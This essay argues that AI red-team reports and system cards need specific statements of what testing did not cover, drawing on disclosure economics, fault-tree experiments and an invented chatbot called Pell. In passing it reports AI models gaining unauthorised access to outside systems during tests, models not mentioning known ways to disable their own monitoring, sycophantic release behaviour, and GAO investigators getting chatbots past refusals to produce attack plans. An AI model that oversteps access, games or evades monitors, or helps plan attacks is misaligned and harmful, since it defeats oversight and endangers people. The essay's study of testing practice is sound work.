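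Coverage is harder to measure in red-teaming than in auditing. A company's accounts have a total, so an auditor can work out how much of the stock was in a flooded warehouse and couldn't be checked. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI system can cause harm, so nobody can calculate what share of them a red team examined. Many red-team reports are closer to what accountants call agreed-upon procedures, in which the client agrees to a set of checks and the accountant reports the findings without giving any assurance. The accountant states this in the report, so readers know that they must draw their own conclusions. System cards usually have no such statement. Developers also add conclusions to the test results, such as Anthropic's judgement of how hard its cybersecurity safeguards are to break.

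### How much half the coverage is worth

A calculation shows how much a reader's confidence should depend on coverage. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1/2 chance that a chatbot has a serious flaw. Testing finds 80% of the flaws in the areas it covers and never reports a flaw that doesn't exist. The testers report finding none.

If 50 of 100 such chatbots have a flaw, testers who covered everything would find 40 of the flaws and miss 10. The 50 sound chatbots would also give null results, so there would be 60 null results, 10 of them from flawed chatbots. A reader who assumes full coverage should therefore put the chance of a flaw after a null result at 10/60, or 1/6.

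Now suppose the testers covered only half of the places where the flaw could be, and it is equally likely to be in either half. Of the 50 flawed chatbots, 25 have the flaw in the tested half, and the testers miss 5 of these. The other 25 have it in the untested half, so the testers miss them all. There are now 80 null results, 30 of them from flawed chatbots, so a reader who knows the coverage should put the chance of a flaw at 3/8.

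The chance of a flaw is more than twice as high in the second case, although the testers could have published the same sentence in both. In general, if *p* is the starting probability of a flaw, *d* the share of flaws that testing finds in the places it covers, and *c* the share of places tested, the probability of a flaw after testing finds none is *p*(1 − *cd*)/(1 − *pcd*). The table gives the results for a starting probability of 1/2.

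| Share of places tested | Testing finds 80% of flaws | Testing finds every flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One quarter | 44% | 43% |
| One half | 37.5% | 33% |
| Three quarters | 29% | 20% |
| All | 17% | 0% |

Testing the same half more thoroughly makes little difference, because 25 of the 30 remaining flaws are in the half that nobody tested. Even if the testers found every flaw in the tested half, the chance of a flaw would fall only from 37.5% to 33%, which is still twice the figure for ordinary testing of the whole system. Similarly, under the rule of three, thousands of extra English trials hardly lowered the bound on failures across all languages.

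The example assumes the flaw is equally likely to be anywhere. Testers who know their subject will look first where they expect trouble. If the tested half contained 90% of the likely flaws, finding nothing would lower the chance of a flaw to about 22%, which is much closer to the 17% for full coverage. A developer that chose its tests well can reasonably object to a simple count of areas as a measure of its coverage. To make this objection convincing, it would need to say which areas it left out and why it expected fewer problems there.

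Overconfidence causes a bad decision only when the correct estimate and the mistaken one fall on opposite sides of the threshold for acting. Suppose a company will launch the chatbot if the chance of a flaw is below 25% and will otherwise pay for more tests. It would launch if it assumed full coverage, but would pay for more tests if it knew the testers had covered only half. If its threshold were 10%, it would pay for more tests either way.

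### Why readers might treat silence as bad news

A reader who doesn't know what a red-team exercise covered need not assume that it covered everything. A well-known argument in economics implies that a rational reader would assume nearly the opposite. Sanford Grossman, in *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good news and bad news*, both made versions of it in 1981. They wrote about sellers and buyers, but the reasoning applies to developers and their readers.

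Suppose equal numbers of developers have tested 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the relevant risk areas. Each can prove its figure or say nothing, but cannot lie. If readers assumed that a silent developer had average coverage, 60%, then developers with 80% or 100% would benefit from publishing. Readers would then realise that the silent developers had at most 60%, and 40% on average, so those with 60% would publish too. That would lower the average among the rest to 30%, and those with 40% would publish. Only the developers with 20% would have no reason to publish, and readers would correctly take silence to mean the lowest coverage.

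In the earlier example, if coverage is 20%, the chance of a flaw after a null result is about 46%, hardly less than before the test. If readers reasoned in this way, they would take almost no assurance from a report without a coverage statement, so it couldn't mislead them. Developers with good coverage would also publish their coverage even if no rule required it.

The argument for treating a developer's silence as bad news works only if readers know that the developer has the information, publishing it would take little effort and do little harm, and readers can check what the developer publishes. None of these conditions holds reliably in red-teaming. A developer can't disclose a risk it never thought of. It may also have a good reason for silence, such as not wanting to show attackers which filter is untested, so a sensible reader would not always assume the worst. And outsiders rarely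 see the attempts, so they can't easily check a claim of 80% coverage.

To treat silence as bad news, readers must also notice that something is missing. In the example with the five groups of developers, a missing coverage figure is obvious because everyone knows that each developer has one. A system card that omits Swahili results may not show that they are missing. A counselling service may read 200 pages of results without thinking to ask about Swahili, and then it cannot treat the omission as bad news.

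### An experiment on withheld information

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information decided whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The theory predicts that senders will disclose almost everything because receivers will punish silence.

Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information. The amount they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted in line with their own stated beliefs, so they were not simply careless. Many of them believed that the withheld information was better than it was. Jin and colleagues conclude that, without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence.

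This is good evidence that people don't automatically treat silence as bad news. The game also made scepticism easy, because receivers knew that the sender's main decision was whether to withhold information. A reader of a system card has to work out both what is missing and whether somebody chose to omit it, so they are probably less sceptical than the receivers in the game.

But unlike a player in a laboratory game, a company choosing an AI product can question the developer, hire an expert or run its own tests, and it usually has more money at stake. Some receivers in the game were suitably sceptical, and large buyers may employ people like them.

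A player who learns after each round what the sender was hiding can become more sceptical, but a counselling service that wrongly assumed its chatbot was safe in Swahili would learn of its mistake only if a client complained or somebody reviewed the conversations, perhaps months later. Someone who reviews system cards for a living sees many more cases and can compare what developers left out with what later went wrong.

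According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, a practical lesson from this research is that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". In red-teaming, this could mean teaching buyers to ask what a developer left out, as well as getting developers to state it.

### Missing branches in a fault tree

An experiment published in 1978 by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein is closer to the case of a reader with an incomplete list. They used a fault tree, an engineering diagram of the ways a system can fail, to show why a car might not start. The full version had six main branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism, plus a seventh for all other problems.

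*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment and its results. One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw versions without three of the six main branches. Each participant estimated how many of every 100 starting failures were due to each branch shown, including "all other problems". Those who saw a shortened tree should have attributed the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems".

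| Group | People | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share that would match the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | – |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students noticed very little of what was missing. In the first shortened version, the absent branches should have added 39 percentage points to "other", but the students added about 6. They gave most of the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

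The instructions warned the students that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", which is why the tree had a branch for other problems. Many system cards include a very similar general disclaimer that testing cannot find everything. The students read the disclaimer and had a box in which to record its effect, but they still gave too little weight to what was missing.

The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, also underestimated the missing causes. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as ordinary people, but the mechanics did somewhat better than that suggests. They moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree. Expertise may help, though with only 29 mechanics in all, the difference could be due to chance. The mechanics still gave "other" only about half of what they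 should have.

In a second study, the researchers replicated the result and also asked how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason. People who saw a shortened tree, which listed fewer possible faults, thought this less likely than people who saw the full one. This result is the closest of these to the argument about red-team reports because it concerns overall confidence in the system.

The experiment does not show which group was right about cars, or how far either estimate was from the truth. The "correct" 46.8% comes from the answers of students who saw the full tree, not from repair records. Those students had seven boxes to fill and may have put something in each, which would exaggerate minor causes such as mischief. The results do show that people's estimates depend heavily on which causes the diagram lists, and a shortened diagram is misleading to that extent.

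Later researchers accepted the effect but disagreed about its cause. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to separate three explanations. The first is availability. People judge something likely when examples come easily to mind, and causes missing from the page don't come to mind easily. The second is ambiguity, because it may be unclear which branch a cause belongs to. If someone leaves the headlights on overnight, the driver could blame the battery or, if the tree has no battery branch, something else that is listed. The third is credibility. People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes.

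Each explanation suggests a different fix for system cards. If the problem is availability, a general disclaimer will do little, because readers won't think about Swahili unless the card mentions it. If readers trust the developer to have covered what matters, the developer could correct them by saying that it chose its tests for another reason, such as cost. If the problem is ambiguity, more precise labels would help, since a reader who sees "harmful content" on a list of tests might assume that it includes self-harm.

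Naming an omission can also make people worry too much. Slovic and colleagues note that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Scientists who worked on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) raised the remote risk that newly created organisms might escape, and many of them soon regretted it as public debate turned to ever more frightening possibilities. A developer could fear the same reaction to a sentence such as "we did not test whether the model helps with nerve agents". This is a real drawback, but readers can correct excessive worry more easily than false assurance, because they can ask the developer about an omission only if they know about it.

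### Do readers of AI reports make the same mistake?

Neither experiment tested people who read AI safety reports, and no published experiment appears to have done so. The participants were players in a game and people thinking about cars. Both groups failed to allow for omissions. The fault-tree result also held for professionals in their own field, which makes it more likely to apply to engineers and purchasing staff, though the size of the effect on them is unknown.

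Researchers could test this directly and at little cost by giving three groups of people who buy AI products different versions of the same system card. One version would only list the tests, one would add a general disclaimer, and one would name the untested areas. The researchers could then ask each group how likely the product was to fail in one of those areas and whether they would buy it. If the first two groups gave similar answers and the third was more cautious, that would support the argument. If all three gave the same answers, readers either already allow for omissions or ignore statements about coverage. The researchers could tell these apart by adding a fourth group who read that the developer had tested everything.

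It is also hard to show that anyone has acted on such a mistake. There are few clear public cases of a company, official or journalist citing a partial test as proof that a whole AI system is safe. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the most important decisions, such as a hospital's choice of chatbot, usually happen in private, and few people write down how they interpreted a report.

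The nearest well-documented case is OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update after good results on tests that did not measure sycophancy. The people who decided to release it worked at OpenAI and, unlike outside readers of a published report, could have looked at the full list of tests. The case therefore supports the claim that people give partial results too much weight, but not the claim that silence in a report causes them to do so. If OpenAI's own staff did not allow enough for a missing test, outsiders with less information seem likely to do no better.

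Published comparisons can lead readers to the same mistake without anyone stating it outright. A journalist who accurately quotes Anthropic's phrase "safer than its predecessor" but omits the company's definition turns a claim about one set of evaluations into a claim about everything the model does.

### A failure found is different

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reported a test in which safeguards failed. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Two of the platforms gave them information for building and detonating a bomb designed to cause mass casualties. The other two helped plan attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. The responses included specific targets, locations, timing and methods, and each platform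 took less than 12 hours to produce a plan.

In every case, the investigators' prompts triggered safeguards. Platforms refused, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these measures with common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check that the plans were viable. It notes that the information was not new, but that the platforms combined it within hours, when this might otherwise take weeks or months.

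The central finding hardly depends on what GAO left out. One verified plan shows that a platform could produce such a plan in spring 2026, and it would show this even if GAO had skipped every other kind of attack and every language except English. In the earlier chatbot example, if testing never reports a flaw that doesn't exist, finding one raises the chance that the system is flawed to 100%, whether the testers covered all of the system or a tenth of it.

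GAO's test coverage would have mattered a great deal if it had found nothing. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of reporting by 11 outlets, reports that GAO randomly assigned two platforms to the bomb scenario and two to the grid scenario, and tested each platform once. Four refusals would have shown only that one team failed once on each platform with one kind of attack. A headline such as "AI platforms refuse to help terrorists" would have gone far beyond that evidence, though it would have had the same grammatical form as the headlines that did appear.

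Even a positive finding has a limited scope. GAO's results do not show how often an attacker would succeed. They also can't show which platform is safest, because GAO's summary does not identify which platform produced which plan, and the platforms faced different tasks. A platform that helped plan an attack on the grid might have refused to help with a bomb. The companies may also have changed their products since the spring. GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

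Verification matters for a positive finding much as coverage matters for a null result. If nobody had checked the platforms' plans, GAO might have reported a failure that was less serious than it looked, because the plans could have been confidently worded nonsense. GAO's checks make this unlikely, although nobody could carry out an attack to make sure.

The Stochastic Parrot found that news outlets varied in how much they reported about these limits: the single test of each platform, the small sample and the lack of new information. Outlets also described the safeguards differently. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported that the safeguards had failed to prevent the plans, while ABC News (2026) mentioned the safeguards in its headline, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, without saying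 that they had failed. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who reads only that the safeguards "failed" may not realise that they had first refused requests or suspended accounts.

In this case GAO stated the limits of its testing, but some accounts of its report left them out, so not every reader learned of them. This made a worrying result look somewhat more general. After a null result, the same omission would make a system look safer than the tests had shown.

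### The charge of "security theater"

In the subtitle of their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues ask whether AI red-teaming is security theater, a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They accept that red-teaming may be a valuable idea and that companies may use it effectively behind closed doors, but they think pointing to it as an answer to every possible risk comes close to theater.

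Feffer and colleagues base this charge partly on public comments that companies and others sent to NIST about the Biden executive order. From these and their wider survey, they conclude that the way people publicly describe red-teaming does more to reassure regulators and other worried parties than to offer a concrete solution. This is evidence about what the comments contained, but they did not measure whether any regulator was reassured, so their charge relies on the same assumption about readers as the four-premise argument.

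The best reply to the criticism that red-teaming is theater is that it finds real failures and developers fix them, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra. An exercise that leads to a fix is not theater, even if it covers only a small part of what could go wrong.

Feffer and colleagues cite a remark from earlier writers on red-teaming that supports this reply. Those writers say that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less information about weaknesses. A team that expects its findings to count as a verdict on the product has a reason to play them down, which it would not have if it were only looking for problems.

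Developers who fix what a red team finds benefit from the exercise even if nobody outside hears about it. But a customer who reads "we conducted extensive red-teaming" learns neither what the testers found nor where they looked, and gains little except a feeling of safety. The charge that red-teaming merely reassures people is therefore fair when a developer uses such a sentence to answer a question that its tests did not address, but not when developers use the results and state the limits of the exercise.

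Treating red-team reports more like audits could also encourage developers to plan narrower exercises, because readers might count every reported gap against them, as investors may count a qualified opinion against a company. A team told to test only biological weapons risks, and only in English, could finish its plan and report no gaps, while a team that covered nine of ten planned risk areas would have to report one. Readers could compare the two fairly only if both teams also stated what they had excluded from the start.

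## What a useful coverage statement contains

Suppose a developer has found no harmful advice on self-harm and wants to warn readers about what it didn't test. A general disclaimer such as "our testing was not exhaustive" would be no use to the counselling service from earlier sections. The developer could write this instead:

> We did not test for self-harm advice in Swahili, because none of our testers speaks it. We have no other evidence about how the model behaves in Swahili. Our finding on self-harm applies only to English and French.

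The service now knows what the developer left out, why, whether other evidence makes up for it, and which finding it limits.

A coverage statement has to describe each omission specifically enough for readers to tell whether it concerns them. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered only threats that arise largely from the model's own actions, and excluded those in which people intentionally do harm. A reader worried about terrorists using the model would know to look elsewhere.

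The reason also suggests a remedy. Here the developer could hire a Swahili speaker, or the service could lend it a counsellor.

Other evidence can sometimes support a conclusion that the developer's own evidence does not. In February 2026, the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own later evaluations supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field. Readers of the review can see that the conclusion rests mainly on evidence from outside Anthropic's report.

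A developer should also state which conclusions each omission affects. A lack of Swahili tests, for example, limits a claim that the model is safe, but a leak that testers found in English is still a valid finding. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic issued a correction clarifying that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. Any claim about the rest of the system therefore needed other support.

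Real statements often have only some of these parts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic notes that the paper does not cover another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5, and that the company plans to assess those transcripts too. Readers learn what is missing and what should follow, but not why Anthropic left it for later. They also have to work out that Anthropic's finding of no other equally severe cases applies to the 481 million transcripts it searched, not the institute's.

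### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a much longer attempt to state limits. It assesses whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe by acting against Anthropic's intentions, speeding up research, or helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its scope is broader than a red-team report's, but it also has to explain what its evidence doesn't cover.

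The section on misaligned models mainly assesses Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It has separate headings for limitations, considerations outside its scope, and other models, so a reader can find these from the contents list without searching 186 pages.

Anthropic names four limitations. Its models may be better at evading oversight and may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Some harmful behaviour may appear only in particular circumstances, where it could be harder to find and more damaging than the company expects.

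Most developers could copy those four sentences into their own reports, but they are more useful in this one because Anthropic connects at least one of them to its argument. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models were good at evading oversight, so a sceptical reader knows which claim to examine first.

Anthropic also clearly states the limits on time and models. Its report covers events up to 15 July and assesses only models that existed then, although it considers whether their misbehaviour could spread to later ones. A customer who began using Fable 5.1 in September can tell that the report does not assess that model.

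Other exclusions are harder to find or to justify. Anthropic does not treat cyberattacks as one of its main threats. thezvi understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company needs to address them in practice. Anthropic also excludes attacks by national governments when it assesses the security of its model weights, and that exclusion appears much later, in the report's sixth section.

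Anthropic also redacted one incident entirely. It had asked Mythos 5 to review a draft with access to internal documents, and later published the model's criticisms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 ranked the redacted incident among the most informative about the model's alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Even one sentence on the kind of incident and the conclusions it affected would have helped readers judge how much they were missing.

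### METR's review of the report

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report for METR in October. Before giving any findings in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they state that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and that their review is "relatively lightweight". They also explain that they agreed to do it before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, and had less access to information than those terms describe.

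They also disclose that Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes that did not alter their conclusions.

Readers learn from two short paragraphs that METR checked an argument, did not test the models for this review, and had nothing removed by Anthropic. The paragraph on scope and access would be more useful if it included the hours spent on the review and the claims the reviewers would have checked with more access. The veto also creates a problem that no statement in a published review can solve, because if Anthropic had vetoed a harsher review of another report, the public might never have known about that review.

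METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how to describe evidence the public can't see. METR had much more access for this assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR discloses the redactions at the top and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusions, but they know how far they are relying on METR's judgement.

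### An invented example

The company, product and results in this example are invented. A company sells a chat assistant called Pell through a phone app and a programming interface. It publishes this account of a red-team exercise:

> Six testers red-teamed Pell for two weeks, in English, Spanish and Arabic. In 1,400 conversations they got nine harmful answers, all leaks of personal data, and we have fixed the fault. They got no harmful advice on self-harm.

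Every sentence is accurate. The company could add this coverage statement:

> The testers typed to version 3.2 in our phone app, with its filters on, from 1 to 14 June. They held 800 conversations in English, 500 in Spanish, 100 in Arabic and none in other languages. They looked only for self-harm advice, help with violence and leaks of personal data. We planned to test self-harm in Arabic, but our only Arabic-speaking tester left after three days. We have no other evidence about it, so our self-harm finding covers only English and Spanish. We left out the programming interface because most customers use the app. The interface has the same model without the app's filters, so our self-harm finding does not apply to it. We left out voice and images because two weeks was too short to test them. In April we found no self-harm advice in spoken English conversations with version 3.1, but we have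 not compared the two versions. No conversation lasted more than twenty minutes, so our self-harm finding is weaker for people who talk to Pell for hours. After the fix we sent the nine successful attacks again and all failed. We did not look for new attacks.

The table shows which conclusions each version permits.

| Conclusion | Without the coverage statement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Pell could leak personal data when the testers tried it | Yes | Yes, in version 3.2 of the app |
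| The fix works | Only on the company's word | Yes for the nine known attacks, unknown for others |
| Testers failed to get self-harm advice in short typed chats in English and Spanish | No, because the reader doesn't know the conditions | Yes |
| Pell handles self-harm safely in Arabic | No, but many readers would assume it | No, because nobody tested it |
| Pell handles self-harm safely through the programming interface | No, but nothing warns the reader | No, because the filters are missing |
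| Pell gives safe advice about medicines | No | No, because testers did not look for this harm |

The coverage statement permits few extra conclusions. It mainly helps readers see which conclusions the exercise doesn't support and what they could do about it. A counselling service might use Pell in the app for English speakers, ask the company for an Arabic test, and decide against the programming interface. The statement is about 200 words long and required no further testing, since the company only had to count its conversations and record what went wrong with its plan.

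### Objections to publishing omissions

One objection is that naming untested areas may help attackers. Red teams do produce information hazards, details that could help someone misuse a system. For example, Ahmad and colleagues describe how testers got past DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit images with "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. If it had announced that nobody had tested visual synonyms, it would have given attackers the idea.

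Disclosing a general omission, such as testing only in English, carries little of this risk, so a developer can publish it immediately and add the details after fixing the weakness. Ahmad and colleagues suggest several things developers might disclose, including the model versions, the dates and categories of testing, and the testers' backgrounds, none of which is a method of attack.

Withholding details is easier to justify when the model itself might be the attacker. thezvi reports that some simple methods can disable Anthropic's monitoring of its models' work inside the company, and that the models did not mention them when asked to guess the monitoring's main weaknesses. If a public report described these methods, later models could learn them from their training data. Filtering the data might not prevent this. For example, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had again accidentally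 trained models on transcripts it meant to exclude. It would make sense to tell the public that the weaknesses exist and show the details only to trusted reviewers.

A coverage statement can be short, although critics can also object that the list of untested things has no end. Pell's makers covered thousands of subjects with the phrase "no other harms", and a short list of tested languages shows that all others were untested. Pell's makers need to name only the omissions that a reader would otherwise expect the tests to cover, such as features the company sells, languages it advertises and risks named in its own policies.

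This still leaves the omissions nobody thought of. In its February report, Anthropic "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", The Next Web reports. Roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with Claude models on those platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 while the filters for biological weapons were off. If Anthropic had published a full list of the routes it had considered, someone who worked on the platforms might have noticed the omission. Anthropic later raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely.

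Long caveats often go unread, and coverage of the August report supports this. According to The Next Web, most outlets led with the new misalignment rating, while the account of the contractors' chats was in the fourth section. Developers can reduce the problem by putting the most important limit in the finding itself. "No self-harm advice in typed English and Spanish" is only five words longer than "no self-harm advice", and a journalist who quotes the whole phrase will include the limit.

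A stated omission can become an excuse for not testing. A company could write "we did not test self-harm in Arabic" every year and treat the matter as settled. Saying nothing would make the test even easier to avoid, though, because customers wouldn't know to ask about it. Giving a reason and a date for the missing test makes the excuse easier to challenge. If the company blames the loss of one tester in June and has hired nobody by December, readers can see that the loss no longer explains the omission. But disclosure doesn't make an untested product safe, and a service with many Arabic-speaking clients should wait for the test or choose another product.

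### Fuller versions, fixed lists and summaries

If a public statement would reveal too much, a developer can give a fuller version to a regulator or outside reviewer. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) removed text that could increase misuse or reveal commercial secrets, but it showed METR the full version and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In a later review, METR (2026) drew partly on five passages missing from the public version of an earlier report, and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see. This arrangement helps customers only if the reviewer can tell them about important omissions. A regulator with legal powers might be able to disclose them without the developer's permission, but METR worked under agreements that let Anthropic redact its reviews.

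A fixed list of items would make omissions easier to notice. Every report could have entries for risk areas, languages, modalities, deployment surfaces, the model version, safeguards and the length of conversations. For each, the developer would write what it tested, how many attempts it made and what it left out. The form would need separate answers for "we found no failure" and "we did not test". METR found a similar confusion in the February survey, where Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Even a complete form can't list new kinds of harm in advance.

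Readers who see only the headline result need a short summary beside it. Above its executive summary, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of four developers, lists the exact dates covered and includes one sentence about redactions. METR (2026) opens its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 by noting that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the text. It then explains that it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and had ten business days of access for its own tests.

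Such a summary has no room for reasons or other evidence, so it has to point to a full statement. Pell's makers could print this beside their result: "We found no self-harm advice in short typed chats in English and Spanish in the app. We did not test self-harm in Arabic, and we did not test voice, images or the programming interface at all."
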